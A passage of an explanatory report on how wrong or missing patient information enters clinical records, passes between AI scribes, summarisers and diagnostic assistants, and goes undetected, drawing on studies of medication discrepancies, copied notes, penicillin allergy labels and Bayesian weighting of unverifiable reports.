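# Wrong Patient Information in Clinical AI Decision Support: How Errors Enter, Spread and Go Undetected

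## How clinical AI tools get their information about a patient

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician or a patient advice about a particular patient's diagnosis or treatment. Such software has existed for a long time and takes many forms. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates part of it as medical devices. The FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) describes a range that includes pop-up alerts, standard order sets and diagnostic aids. Many newer products use a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text that answers in text. An LLM can take in a whole paragraph about a patient, whereas older software took a few fixed fields.

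Clinical AI tools work from what the patient says, what a clinician types, and what is in the electronic health record (EHR), the digital file of notes, medication lists, test results and diagnoses that a hospital or practice keeps on each patient. Some of this information is wrong, and Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) write in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* that clinical AI systems "increasingly act on context they cannot verify".

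### What each kind of tool reads

A diagnostic assistant suggests what might be wrong with a patient and what to do next. *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2025) lists its inputs as the patient's history, examination findings, laboratory results and imaging. The simplest way to provide this information is for a clinician to type it into a text box, but a typed question contains only what the clinician knew and thought worth typing. Clinicians type questions into OpenEvidence, a medical question-answering service that had 703,265 monthly users in June 2026, up from 355 in January 2024, according to a *JAMA* study that Harvard Medical School summarised in *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* (2026). Clinical decision making accounted for 51.9% of the queries and diagnosis for 13.9%.

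The other route is a connection to the EHR. OpenEvidence now offers US hospitals one free of charge (Hughes, 2026, *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals*). In September 2026 OpenAI linked ChatGPT to the records software of Epic, a large US vendor. A clinician can ask what has changed since the last visit and get an answer that draws on notes, laboratory results, medications and specialists' documents, with references to the chart. OpenAI's *Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT* (2026) reports that physicians rated 99.1% of responses safe, over 4,363 ratings. That figure describes how the model handles a chart, and the announcement does not report how often the charts were correct. A model that reads the whole chart also reads its outdated entries.

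Medication checkers use a patient's active medicines, allergies, diagnoses and recent test results to warn of interactions, unsuitable doses and drugs the patient should avoid. If a drug is missing from the medicine list, the checker doesn't warn about it, and the screen looks the same as it would if there were no problem.

AI scribes capture the conversation between patient and clinician, pick out the medical content and arrange it as a clinical note. *The Promise of Ambient AI Technology in Medical Education* describes this process plainly. Some scribes receive only the conversation. In the audit *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), three commercial products each received the same 142 consultations without the patients' records. Scribes that hospitals have integrated with their EHR often start with some information from the record.

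An AI scribe that only records sound can miss details that a patient shows but doesn't say. For example, a patient may hold up a box of medicine without reading out the label. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* reports a test on 100 simulated medication histories, in which a scribe got the strength and form of the medicines right 97% of the time with video and 28% of the time with sound alone.

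Scribes are also starting to do more than write notes. Epic has one that queues up orders from the conversation, and a separate feature that summarises the existing chart before the visit, which clinicians use more than 16 million times a month. *What Epic is signaling for 2026*, in Becker's Hospital Review, described plans for a search function that answers questions from notes, orders, medications, imaging and billing data. Such use is now common. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, 28% of the 1,342 physicians who answered the question used AI to write up visits, charts or billing codes, 28% used it to summarise charts, and 17% used it to help with diagnosis.

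An intake chatbot questions the patient before the visit, on a phone or through the hospital's website, and sends the clinician a summary. It relies mainly on the patient's answers and has little other information to check them against.

Consumer health chatbots answer the patient directly. Some use only what the user types, while others also read the user's records. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) announced that US users could connect their medical records and Apple Health data, so that the chatbot can draw on medications, laboratory results, recent visits, sleep and activity. OpenAI warns these users that a medicine may stay on the list after they stop taking it, and asks them to correct what is out of date. Checking the record therefore falls to patients, who may not remember a drug's name.

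These tools all use one another's output. A scribe's note goes into the EHR, a summariser condenses the EHR, and a diagnostic assistant reads the summary. Ye and colleagues sort medical LLMs into four levels of autonomy, from tools that only explain medical terms to agents that draft orders for a clinician to approve. They argue that each level inherits the unsolved problems of the levels below it. A wrong medication list is one problem that can be inherited this way.

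### A forgotten blood thinner

The following case is invented. A 58-year-old man had a blood clot in the lung three months ago. The hospital that treated him started him on apixaban, a blood thinner, but its records do not connect with his usual hospital's. Today he slips on a step, hits his head and goes to his usual hospital's emergency department. He has a bruise and a mild headache, he never passed out, and his examination is normal.

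A nurse asks a man what medicines he takes. He mentions a blood pressure tablet and a statin but forgets the apixaban. The medication list in the EHR also has only those two drugs. The doctor types a summary into a diagnostic assistant and asks whether the man needs a head CT scan. The assistant responds that a scan is unnecessary on these findings and that he can go home with written advice about warning signs. The doctor agrees. An AI scribe drafts the note, with the same two drugs under "Medications", and the doctor signs it.

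Blood thinners make bleeding inside the skull more likely and harder to stop, and many doctors would scan a patient who takes one even without other warning signs. The advice was reasonable for the man in the summary. It was risky for the man in the room. Somebody could have caught the omission at any of six points:

1. The nurse's question. "Do you take anything to thin your blood?" jogs the memory better than "What medicines do you take?"
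2. The medication list. Medication reconciliation means comparing a patient's recorded medicines with other sources to find and correct differences. A pharmacy's dispensing history or a call to his wife might have turned up the apixaban.
3. The doctor's summary. A question about past illnesses would probably have brought out the clot, and a recent clot with no blood thinner is odd enough to prompt another question.
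4. The assistant's answer. The program could have asked whether the man takes a blood thinner, or made its advice conditional on his not taking one.
5. The doctor's reading of that answer. The patient was still in the building. What works against a second look is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice against other evidence or without looking for any.
6. The signature on the note. Comparing the draft with the conversation would have found nothing wrong, because the scribe wrote down what the man said. The man himself might have spotted the gap if he had read the note at home, next to his pill box.

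The FDA guidance recommends that software show the clinician missing, corrupted or unexpected input values, so that the clinician can judge the advice independently. That would help with a blank medication list, but this list was missing only one line and looked complete. The FDA also holds that a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis of advice on a critical, time-sensitive decision, so software for such decisions stays under device regulation. This plausibly covers advice on a head injury in an emergency department, since the guidance includes care recommendations for acute back pain after trauma.

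A month after the note is signed, another doctor or tool opens the chart and finds the same two drugs in the medication list and the emergency note. The agreement looks like confirmation, but nobody checked either document with the hospital that prescribed the apixaban. Later notes may reuse the text, a practice called copy-forward. Linzmayer and Elhadad describe the same problem with diagnoses, where a mistaken one passes from note to note until it reads as confirmed history.

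### Where input errors come from and what form they take

An input error is a false, missing or mistyped item in the information a tool receives about a patient, whoever caused it. This report covers honest errors, such as when people forget, mishear, click on the wrong line or trust an outdated list. Deliberate attacks, in which somebody plants false text to steer a model's answer, are a separate problem.

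Input errors can be sorted by source, which shows who might have caught them, or by form, which shows how a tool or a reader might detect them. Errors from the same source can take different forms, and the same form of error can come from different sources, as these invented examples show.

| Source | False statement | Omission | Wrong number | Misspelling, meaning intact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | Reports a penicillin allergy that was really a viral rash | Forgets the blood thinner | Gives the dose as 5 mg when the tablet is 2.5 mg | Writes "apixiban" on a form |
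| Medication list | Shows a drug the patient stopped last year | Lacks a drug from another hospital | Shows the dose from before an increase | Has "asprin" as a free-text entry |
| Clinician's typing | Puts the pain on the left when it is on the right | Leaves out the vomiting | Enters the age as 85 when it is 58 | Types "headahce" |
| Earlier notes | Turn a suspected diagnosis into a definite one | Drop an allergy | Carry forward an old weight | Repeat "hypertention" |

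A false statement may conflict with something else in the chart, such as when a diabetes drug is listed for a patient with no diabetes and normal blood sugar. A wrong number is sometimes noticeable because it is impossible, but a weight of 77 kg recorded instead of 70 kg looks plausible. Omissions are harder to notice because nothing on the page looks wrong, and the reader needs some reason to expect the missing item.

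A misspelling such as "headahce" wouldn't mislead a clinician and doesn't change the patient's condition, but it is on the list because it might still change an LLM's advice. A typo that turns one drug's name into another's counts as a false statement instead.

### Input errors and hallucinations

A hallucination is false content that a model produces itself, whereas an input error is already in the information the model receives. Fox and colleagues found clear cases of hallucination in their audit: two of the three scribes recorded physical examinations that could not have taken place, because the consultations were by telephone. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a cruder error that a scribe introduced at a Dutch cardiology clinic, where it turned the name of the heart drug nebivolol into the Dutch for "patient reports no fun".

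Studies classify these errors differently. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians rated AI-written notes for accidental inclusions, accidental omissions, hallucinations and bias, so a scribe that leaves out an allergy the patient mentioned has made an omission, not a hallucination. The missing allergy isn't an input error for the scribe, which received the correct information, but it is one for the medication checker that reads the note the next day. Whether a falsehood counts as an input error therefore depends on which tool is being considered, and a hallucination by one tool becomes an input error for the next tool that reads it.

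Clinical AI tools can also invent details when information is missing. By their strict count, Fox and colleagues found at least one failure in 31.3% of the scribes' notes. The rate fell to 24.8% when they excluded invented identities and dates, details that a connected patient record would have supplied.

Checking an output against its source can catch a hallucination, but not an error in the source itself. If the transcript contains no examination, for example, an examination described in the output is false. Fox and colleagues cite a benchmark by Chung and colleagues in which an AI checker with access to the patient's record agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of the statements in generated summaries. If such a checker had the emergency note from the invented case, it would find the two drugs in the record and pass them, because the summary would match its source. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues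 (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, warn that fluent outputs can "amplify false premises". A wrong medication list can be such a premise, and it is easy to miss when every other sentence in the advice is true.

### Patient facts, medical facts and ground truth

"Apixaban increases the risk of bleeding" is a medical fact, a general statement that anyone can check against published sources. "This man takes apixaban" is a patient fact. It concerns one person, and no textbook or web search can confirm it. Much of the recent engineering deals with medical facts. The September release from OpenAI, for instance, also connected ChatGPT to official sources such as PubMed, which indexes medical papers, and DailyMed, which holds drug labels. Those connections help a model get the bleeding risk right, but they don't include any record of which drugs the man takes.

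The FDA guidance makes the same distinction, though the agency does not point it out. General medical information, such as clinical studies and guidelines, should be independently verified, accurate and free of material omissions. For patient information, the test is whether that type of information is relevant to care and whether accepted sources support its relevance. A medication list easily passes this test because medicines are widely accepted as relevant, even if that particular list is wrong. The guidance also recommends that makers state data quality requirements for their inputs, leaving it to clinics to meet them.

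Ground truth is the patient's actual state, the standard for judging whether a report or diagnosis is correct. The doctor in the emergency department has to make decisions without knowing it. Even a blood test may not show whether a patient takes apixaban, because routine clotting tests can come back normal in someone who does.

Time does not always help either. If the man comes back two days later, drowsy and confused, his wife may bring his pill box and reveal the omission. If he recovers without trouble, nobody has a reason to check, and the note stays uncorrected. Some facts about a patient can never be established, such as whether a rash forty years ago was an allergic reaction to penicillin. Others are lost within hours. How easily the man bleeds today depends partly on whether he took this morning's tablet, and he may not be sure whether he did.

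## Surveys and chart audits: how often histories, medication lists and notes are wrong

To count input errors, researchers need something to compare the record with, and the patient's actual state is seldom available. They have instead used what patients admit later, what a pharmacist can reconstruct from pill bottles, what another page of the same chart shows and, for one kind of error, a medical test. The choice of substitute matters more than the sample size, because an error that appears in both the record and the substitute goes uncounted.

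### What patients leave out

Levy, Scherer and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence of and Factors Associated With Patient Nondisclosure of Medically Relevant Information*, asked 4,510 US adults whether they had "ever avoided telling a health care provider" any of seven things. One sample, with a mean age of 36, came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where people do small online tasks for pay. The other came from a commercial web panel of people aged 50 and over. In the younger sample, 81.1% reported holding back at least one of the seven, compared with 61.4% in the older sample.

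| Ever avoided telling a clinician that they... | Younger sample (2,011 people) | Older sample (2,499 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreed with a recommendation | 45.7% | 31.4% |
| Did not understand instructions | 31.8% | 24.3% |
| Had an unhealthy diet | 24.5% | 20.3% |
| Did not take a prescribed medicine as instructed | 22.5% | 17.6% |
| Did not exercise, or not regularly | 22.2% | 21.6% |
| Took a certain medicine | 15.5% | 10.4% |
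| Took someone else's prescription medicine | 13.9% | 8.8% |

The top two rows account for much of the two large totals, but a patient who doesn't mention a disagreement adds nothing false to the chart that day. For a medication checker, the rows about medicines matter most. Between one in ten and one in six people had deliberately not mentioned a medicine. Patients who skip their tablets without telling anyone cause a different problem, because the list correctly shows what doctors prescribed but not what the patient is taking.

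For each thing they had withheld, respondents ticked their reasons. The most common was not wanting to be judged or lectured, ticked 81.8% of the time in the younger sample and 64.1% in the older. Embarrassment and not wanting to take up the clinician's time also ranked high. The belief that the information didn't matter was a reason more than a third of the time in the younger sample and a third of the time in the older, but patients are badly placed to judge this. Both samples ticked "I didn't want this information in my medical record" about a third of the time. The survey dates from 2015, before AI scribes, and software that records the whole conversation probably hasn't made that reason less common.

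These figures count anyone who has ever hidden information from a doctor. Someone who lied about exercise once, twenty years ago, counts the same as someone who hides their use of a sleeping pill at every appointment, so 15.5% can't be converted into a rate per visit. Both samples were online volunteers. Levy and colleagues suspect that their figures are too low, since people who hide things from doctors may also hide them from researchers. They also found that people in worse health were slightly more likely to have withheld something, so the most complicated charts may also have the most gaps.

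The survey counts only what respondents later admit to withholding, so it misses anything they forgot. The man with the forgotten blood thinner would have answered "no" in good faith. Arthur Barsky's review *Forgetting, Fabricating, and Telescoping* (2002) covers such memory errors. Telescoping means remembering an event as more recent than it was, which matters when a clinician needs to know whether chest pain started last week or last month. Barsky argues that patients' accounts of their symptoms are unstable enough that a sincere answer today may differ from an equally sincere one a few months earlier.

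Levy and colleagues cite a review of cancer patients in which between 20% and 77% had not told their clinicians about complementary medicines. A common reason was that the clinician hadn't asked.

### Medication lists

Pharmacists use the term "best possible medication history" for the most accurate list of a patient's medicines that anyone can reconstruct. Someone, often a pharmacist or pharmacy technician, compiles it by conducting a structured interview with the patient or a carer, checking the medicine containers, and getting the dispensing record from the community pharmacy. *Analysis of the discrepancies identified during medication reconciliation on patient admission* describes how twelve hospitals applied this method. The investigator then compares the list with the drugs the admitting doctor ordered and notes every difference. Doctors often stop or change a drug on purpose at admission,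 so the investigator asks them which differences they intended. Studies count the remaining differences, called unintended discrepancies, as errors.

*Unintended Medication Discrepancies at the Time of Hospital Admission* (Cornish, Knowles and colleagues, 2005) studied 151 patients at a Toronto teaching hospital who reported taking at least four regular prescription drugs. Ward staff had 48 hours after admission to catch mistakes in the ordinary way, but 81 patients (53.6%) still had at least one unintended medication discrepancy. Of the 140 discrepancies, 65 were omissions of a drug the patient regularly took, 35 were wrong doses, 24 wrong frequencies and 16 wrong drugs.

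Three hospital physicians judged that 38.6% of the discrepancies could have caused moderate to severe discomfort or deterioration, although they agreed only modestly until they had discussed the cases. Wrong drugs were the least common type of discrepancy but appeared the most serious, with 4 of 16 in the most serious class, compared with 3 of 65 omissions.

Some of the serious cases show how an error gets past a careful person. One woman kept her potassium tablets in a bottle labelled with her husband's name and the directions for his anti-inflammatory drug, so the hospital ordered her the anti-inflammatory. Another patient, who was bleeding from the gut, got a blood pressure drug because an old volume of the chart listed it. Two patients with bleeding kept taking their own diclofenac, a painkiller that can cause such bleeding, without their doctors' knowledge while the hospital treated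 them for it. Cornish and colleagues pointed out that a computerised ordering system cannot detect an omitted drug unless it is linked to a pharmacy database.

More recent papers report similar findings. *Implementation of an IT-guided checklist to improve the quality of medication history* cites a systematic review of 22 studies, in which between 10% and 67% of patients had a discrepancy at admission. This wide range probably reflects differences in definition as much as differences between hospitals. Cornish and colleagues note that two earlier studies, with rates of 60% and 67%, had not separated intended changes from mistakes. *The Role of the Clinical Pharmacist in Hospital Admission Medication Reconciliation*, published in August 2025, reports that omissions are still the most common type of discrepancy and that up to 40% of discrepancies arise when patients are admitted, transferred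 or discharged.

Cornish and colleagues admit that no gold standard exists for checking their reconstructed lists of what patients take at home. They could inspect the bottles for 109 of the 151 patients and relied on the pharmacy or a written list for the others. To support their method, they cite an experiment by Dawson and Gray that used people playing patients whose medications were known in advance. Physicians obtained on average 79% of the prescription drugs and 45% of the over-the-counter drugs, while pharmacists obtained all of both. These results may not carry over to real patients, who can forget what they take.

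A best possible medication history will still miss a drug that the patient bought without a prescription and conceals, or one from a pharmacy that nobody called. Dispensing records show which drugs were supplied, not whether the patient took them. The Toronto sample also excluded nursing home residents, as well as people who could not communicate and had no carer to speak for them. It included only patients who reported taking at least four drugs, so someone who took four but remembered three could have been excluded because of the error the study was meant to detect.

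The 53.6% is probably the closest figure to an error rate for the lists that AI tools read. It isn't quite one, because the researchers also compared the reconstructed list with the doctor's orders, which can be wrong even when the list behind them is right. The whole process took a median of 24 minutes per patient, which may explain why hospitals don't do it for everyone.

### Mistakes that patients find in their notes

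Many US patients can now read their doctors' notes online. Bell, Delbanco and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors*, surveyed patients of three US health systems. Of the 22,889 who had read at least one note in the previous year, 21.1% reported finding a mistake, not counting misspellings. Of those, 42.3% thought the worst mistake was somewhat or very serious.

Bell and colleagues sorted 356 descriptions of very serious mistakes. The largest groups concerned diagnoses (27.5%), medical history (23.9%) and medicines or allergies (14.0%). Smaller groups match the wrong numbers and mix-ups that a tool would find hard to detect:

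- One patient found a tenfold dosing error in a note that another physician was using for an infusion.
- A doctor advised a woman to end a pregnancy because an empty gestational sac measured 25 mm. She compared the note with her ultrasound report, which gave 2.5 mm.
- A scan report compared a current size in centimetres with an earlier one in millimetres, and the patient could not tell whether the growth had changed.
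- A wrong body mass index, which is calculated from height and weight, led staff to tell one patient that a heart and lung transplant list was out of the question.
- Twelve people reported confusion of left and right, and 23 found notes about somebody else.

Twenty-three wrong-patient notes among nearly 23,000 readers is about one per thousand readers. This is a minimum, because the researchers sorted only the descriptions of mistakes that patients had rated very serious.

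The survey relied on patients' memory and judgement, and nobody checked their complaints against the charts. Some complaints were probably disagreements rather than errors. For example, a patient may resent the word "indecisive" in a psychiatric note even if it is accurate. Only 21.7% of the people invited answered the survey, and those with complaints may have been more likely to respond.

The design also misses errors that patients do not notice. Among people who had read one note, 9.9% had found a mistake, compared with 27.0% of those who had read four or more. Mistakes were found by 25.6% of people with a master's degree or doctorate and 12.0% of those who had stopped at high school, and health care workers found more than everyone else. Better-educated patients probably read more closely rather than having worse notes, so other patients' notes probably contain as many errors, with more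 of them unnoticed. Patients will also approve notes that repeat their own mistakes.

The share of patients who find errors varies between surveys. It was 12.4% of 210 patients in *Assessment of Patients' Ability to Review Electronic Health Record Information* and 17.8% of 445 in *Patients' Willingness and Ability to Identify and Respond to Errors*. Hagström, Kharko and Hägglund (2026), in *Patient Use of a Comment Function in Electronic Health Records*, cite a Swedish survey in which 35% of patients in general care and about half of those in mental health care had found something wrong.

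Hagström and colleagues studied what patients do about such errors. From 2015 to 2021, people in the Uppsala region could attach comments to their notes and make them visible to clinicians. Of 1,655 comments, 35.7% concerned an inaccuracy, such as a note that named the wrong foot. Clinicians saw a small symbol beside the note and had no legal duty to read the comment. The national patient portal dropped the feature at the end of 2021. Only 659 patients had ever used it this way, in a region of about 400,000 people, so the comments show what kinds of errors a motivated minority will report but are weak evidence of how common errors are.

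### Copied text

Once a false statement is in a note, copying can keep it in the record for years. Wang and colleagues' *Characterizing the Source of Text in Electronic Health Record Progress Notes* (2017) used EHR tools to trace the source of the text in 23,630 hospital progress notes at the University of California, San Francisco. Doctors and students had typed 18% of the text in a typical note. They had copied 46%, and the software had imported the other 36% from elsewhere in the record, according to the AMA's *Copy, paste, repeat*.

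The practice has grown since. Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022), in *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, analysed all 104 million notes that one Pennsylvania health system produced in six years. They marked a run of ten words as duplicate if the same ten words had already appeared in that patient's notes. By that measure, 50.1% of all the text was duplicate, and the share rose from 33.0% in 2015 notes to 54.2% in 2020 notes. Nearly half of the duplicate text came from a different author.

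Steinkamp and colleagues measured copying, not error. They think copying is a rational response to a system that requires a new document for every visit, and they warn against banning it. Repeating a correct diagnosis forty times is tedious but harmless. When a mistake is copied, however, correcting one copy leaves the others in the chart, and a model that summarises the chart reads them all.

How often do people check what they copy? Tsou, Lehmann and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Practices for Copy and Paste in the EHR*, reviewed 51 publications and found one answer in a survey of 143 dermatology residents, 83% of whom had copied another author's account of a patient's medical, social or family history without confirming it. Tsou and colleagues also collected cases in which somebody came to harm:

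- The first note on a feverish infant recorded no exposure to tuberculosis, although the child had recently been in a country where the disease is common. Clinicians copied that line from visit to visit for two weeks. The child turned out to have tuberculous meningitis and suffered lasting damage.
- A chemotherapy patient with a previous lung clot had a note that called for heparin to prevent another. Nobody ever ordered it. The sentence went from note to note for five days, each author presumably taking it as proof that the patient was getting the drug, and soon after discharge the patient had another clot.

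Another patient, who was comatose, was also described in the notes as two days out of surgery for five and a half weeks. The family found out when a doctor began a conversation with them by repeating the error. Cases like these come to light because something went wrong and somebody traced the cause, so they show that copying can produce such errors but not how often it does.

*The Growing Use of Copy-Paste* (Grattan, Florig and colleagues, April 2026) comes closer to an error rate. It reports an audit of a random sample of notes that resident doctors wrote in one intensive care unit in 2022. A reviewer compared only the copied passages with the orders, the log of drugs nurses had given, laboratory results, scan reports and specialists' recommendations from the previous 24 hours. Of 173 notes, 149 (86%) had at least one error in the copied text, with 521 errors in all. Of these errors, 61%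 were omissions, 28% were statements that the chart contradicted, such as "continue heparin" after the heparin had stopped, and 11% were statements that had once been true but were out of date.

That 86% should be treated with some caution. There was only one reviewer, and the software hid everything the residents had typed themselves, so an item missing from the copied text may have been present in the typed text a line below. The reviewer did not audit typed passages, so the error rates of copied and typed text can't be compared. Only outdated statements became more common as the share of copied text rose. Intensive care is also an extreme setting, where a patient's treatment can change several times a day.

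The audit is too lenient in another respect, because it uses the rest of the chart as a substitute for the truth. That works well for drugs that a nurse gave in the unit and logged at the bedside, but not for anything that happened outside the hospital, such as a blood thinner taken at home that is also missing from the medication list.

### Penicillin allergy labels

Penicillin allergy is one of the few patient facts that can be tested directly. In a drug provocation test, which allergists treat as the gold standard, a clinician gives the patient a dose and watches for a reaction. The test is safe enough to use widely. *Frequency of severe reactions following penicillin drug provocation tests* pools 112 studies with 26,595 participants and estimates severe reactions at 0.06%.

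Up to 11.5% of adults in high-income countries have a penicillin allergy label, and more than 90% of such labels are inaccurate, according to *Executive Summary* (Mitri, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025). *Clearance of penicillin allergies via direct oral provocation testing (DOPT)* (Dore, Otto and colleagues, 2025) puts the share of the US population with a label at 10–15% and the true allergy rate below 1%. The ALABAMA trial, reported in *Penicillin allergy assessment pathway versus usual clinical care for primary care patients* (Sandoe, Ahmed and colleagues), randomly assigned people with a label in 51 general practices in England to usual care or an allergy assessment. According to Pulse's *Most penicillin allergy labels in GP records 'incorrect', study finds*, 88% had the label removed, while 8% tested positive and kept it. None of them had a serious reaction.

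Some penicillin allergy labels begin when a child taking the drug gets a rash from the virus that made them ill and the rash is mistaken for an allergy, or when a headache is recorded as an allergy. *Pharmacist-led penicillin allergy interventions and delabeling outcomes* adds that some people have the label because a relative reacted. *Point prevalence survey of antibiotic allergies in hospitalized patients* covered 1,211 inpatients and found that 86% of the antibiotic reactions on record were more than five years old. Older records were less detailed. The chart described the type of reaction in 64% of the older cases, compared with 93% of the recent ones.

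A negative test shows only that the patient is not allergic now. Blumenthal, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Risk of meticillin resistant Staphylococcus aureus and Clostridium difficile*, note that 80% of people with an immediate allergy to penicillin lose it within ten years. Some of the "false" labels were therefore true when they were written. This hardly matters for the next prescription, but it does matter when judging whether the original doctor made a mistake. Selection also raises the measured share of false labels. Dore and colleagues reviewed only patients whose history already put them at low risk, and clinicians are reluctant to give penicillin to anyone who has had a near-fatal reaction to it.

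Blumenthal and colleagues also used British general practice records to compare 64,141 adults who had a newly recorded penicillin allergy with 237,258 similar adults who had taken penicillin and had no allergy label. Over about six years, labelled patients were 1.69 times as likely to acquire MRSA, a bacterium that resists many antibiotics, and 1.26 times as likely to get *C. difficile*, a gut infection that often follows antibiotic treatment. The absolute difference is small, roughly one extra case of MRSA a year for every 2,000 people with the label, but very many people have it. Doctors prescribed alternative antibiotics such as macrolides to labelled patients about four times as often, and the researchers attributed 55% of the extra MRSA risk to these alternatives.

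That study did not test patients for allergy, so the labelled group includes the few who really were allergic and needed the other drugs. The groups may also have differed in ways the records don't capture. Labelled patients had received slightly more antibiotics even before the label, with a median of three prescriptions in the previous year against two, and the researchers adjusted for this. The ALABAMA trial is better evidence that the label itself changes treatment, because it randomly assigned patients to the assessment. After a label was removed, GPs were five times more likely to prescribe a first-choice penicillin for a common infection.

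In the British records, GPs can enter how certain they are of an allergy, and they chose "likely", "certain" or "absolute" for 88% of the patients. About the same proportion of people in the ALABAMA trial lost their allergy label when they were assessed. The patients are different, so the comparison is loose, but a program that relied on the certainty field would be relying on very little information. A doctor who has the label and no test result can only estimate the chance that the label is correct.

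*Association between penicillin allergy labels and serious adverse events in hospitalized patients* cites a study in which GPs and patients often suspected that an allergy record was wrong, but the GPs were still reluctant to change it.

### From wrong information to missed diagnoses

Errors in patient records contributed to misdiagnosis long before language models were connected to those records. *The Frequency of Diagnostic Errors in Outpatient Care* (Singh, Meyer and Thomas, 2014) combined three studies of patient records and estimated that about 5% of US adults, or 12 million people, experience a diagnostic error in outpatient care each year. The estimate extrapolates from a modest number of charts to the whole country, and it includes diagnostic errors from all causes, not only those caused by errors in the record.

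An earlier study by Singh, Giardina and colleagues (2013), *Types and Origins of Diagnostic Errors in Primary Care Settings*, is the better source on how errors originate. The researchers started with 212,165 primary care visits at two large medical centres and selected those followed by unplanned care within 14 days. Physicians reviewed those charts and identified 190 diagnostic errors. Problems with history-taking contributed to more than half of them. Tsou and colleagues report that practitioners had pasted earlier notes into the visit note in 7.4% of the errors, and that copying mistakes contributed to about a third of those (five cases, or 2.6% of all the errors).

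The figure of five is small partly because of the study's design. A missed diagnosis counted only if the patient came back within two weeks. The reviewers also called something an error only if the information available at the first visit should have led to the right diagnosis or to further tests. If a patient forgets to mention a drug that is also missing from the chart, and the doctor reasons correctly from the available information to the wrong conclusion, a reviewer reading the chart will find no missed opportunity. This definition is fair to doctors, who can't act on what nobody told them, but it means that the best-known count of diagnostic errors leaves out many of the errors that bad information causes.

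Accurate information can also mislead. Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023), in *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making*, studied more than 100,000 patients with known heart failure who came to US Veterans Affairs emergency departments short of breath. Both heart failure and a clot in the lung can cause breathlessness. Before the doctor saw the patient, a triage nurse recorded the reason for the visit, and a small share of those notes mentioned heart failure. When they did, doctors were 4.6 percentage points less likely to test for a clot. Only about 13% of all the patients were tested. Ly and colleagues attribute the difference to anchoring, which means giving too much weight to the first diagnosis or piece of information encountered.

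The researchers also counted the clots that doctors had diagnosed by 30 days after the visit, and the rate was about the same whether or not the nurse had written "heart failure". If nurses had written it for patients who looked more like they had heart failure, with swollen legs and a recent weight gain, and who therefore needed fewer clot tests, that group should have had fewer clots. Clots in either group would be missing from the count if they dissolved on their own, or if they killed a patient whose death was recorded as heart failure.

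## Theory: what can be concluded from reports that cannot be checked

A doctor who reads "penicillin allergy" in a chart, or hears that a pain began on Tuesday, usually has no quick way to test whether it is true. Bayes' rule can still give the weight the report deserves, based on how common the disease is, how often the finding occurs with and without the disease, and how often reports of the finding are wrong. The figures below are invented for illustration unless a source is named.

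### A symptom that the patient may not have

Suppose 20% of the patients who come to a clinic with some complaint have a particular disease, and a certain symptom occurs in 80% of patients with the disease and 20% of those without it. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a finding is in people with a disease than in people without it, here 4. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds before the finding by this ratio. A probability of 20% means odds of 1 to 4, so the symptom raises the odds to 1 to 1, or a probability of 50%. Counting patients gives the same result. Among 1,000 patients, 160 of the 200 with the disease have the symptom, as do 160 of the 800 without it, so half of the patients with the symptom have the disease.

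That answer assumes the symptom is certain, but usually the doctor has only a report of it. Suppose the report is right 90% of the time, whether or not the symptom is there. An ill patient's chart can then show the symptom because he has it and the report is right (0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72), or because he lacks it and the report is wrong (0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02), for a total of 0.74. For a well patient the total is 0.18 + 0.08 = 0.26. The ratio falls to 0.74/0.26, about 2.85, and the probability of disease is about 42%.

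| How often the report is right | Likelihood ratio | Probability of disease |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.00 | 50% |
| 99% | 3.85 | 49% |
| 90% | 2.85 | 42% |
| 70% | 1.63 | 29% |
| 50% | 1.00 | 20% |

At 50% the report is a coin toss and the doctor is back where she started.

The loss is much worse for findings that ought to be decisive. A sign that occurs in 80% of the ill and only 1% of the well has a likelihood ratio of 80. If reports of the sign are right 90% of the time, the ratio falls to about 7. No finding reported with that accuracy can have a ratio above 9 (0.9/0.1), however strong the evidence would be if the doctor saw it herself.

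The probability that a report is true can also differ from the accuracy of its source. In the example, the source is right 90% of the time, but only 81% of the reports of the symptom are true, because 288 of every 1,000 patients have the symptom and report it, while 68 report it without having it. *The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind* (Jacobs, 2018) shows that two readings of the same percentage can lead to very different results. A disease affects 1% of people, and a test for it comes out positive in 90% of the ill and 5% of the well, so a positive result means a 15% chance of disease. Somebody reads the result in the dark and is 80% sure that it was positive. If the 80% already takes into account how rare positive results are, Jeffrey's rule applies and the chance of disease is 12%. If the 80% describes only how reliable the glimpse was, the rarity of positive results still has to be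 included, and Pearl's method gives a 3% chance.

The certainty field for allergies in British GP records has the same ambiguity. "Likely" may mean that the GP considered how rare true allergy is and still thought it likely, or only that the patient's account was convincing. Jacobs also points out that the order of the evidence matters under Jeffrey's rule but not under Pearl's method. A tool that adopts each note's stated certainty as it arrives could reach different conclusions if the same notes arrived in a different order.

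The 80% and the 20% could come from past patients. *The Bayesian approach to computer-aided diagnosis*, a section by Bland in a medical statistics textbook, starts from a large set of patients with known diagnoses and counts the symptoms that went with each diagnosis. But those symptoms are reports too. If clinicians collected them with the same 10% error, the counts would already come out near 74% and 26%, and a program that then corrected for the error again would give its patients' reports too little weight.

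### Why false records of rare conditions are so common

Suppose that 1% of 10,000 patients have a rare condition. Of the patients who have it, 95% are labeled with it in their records, but so are 10% of those who don't. That makes 95 true labels and 990 false ones, so only about 9% of the labels are true.

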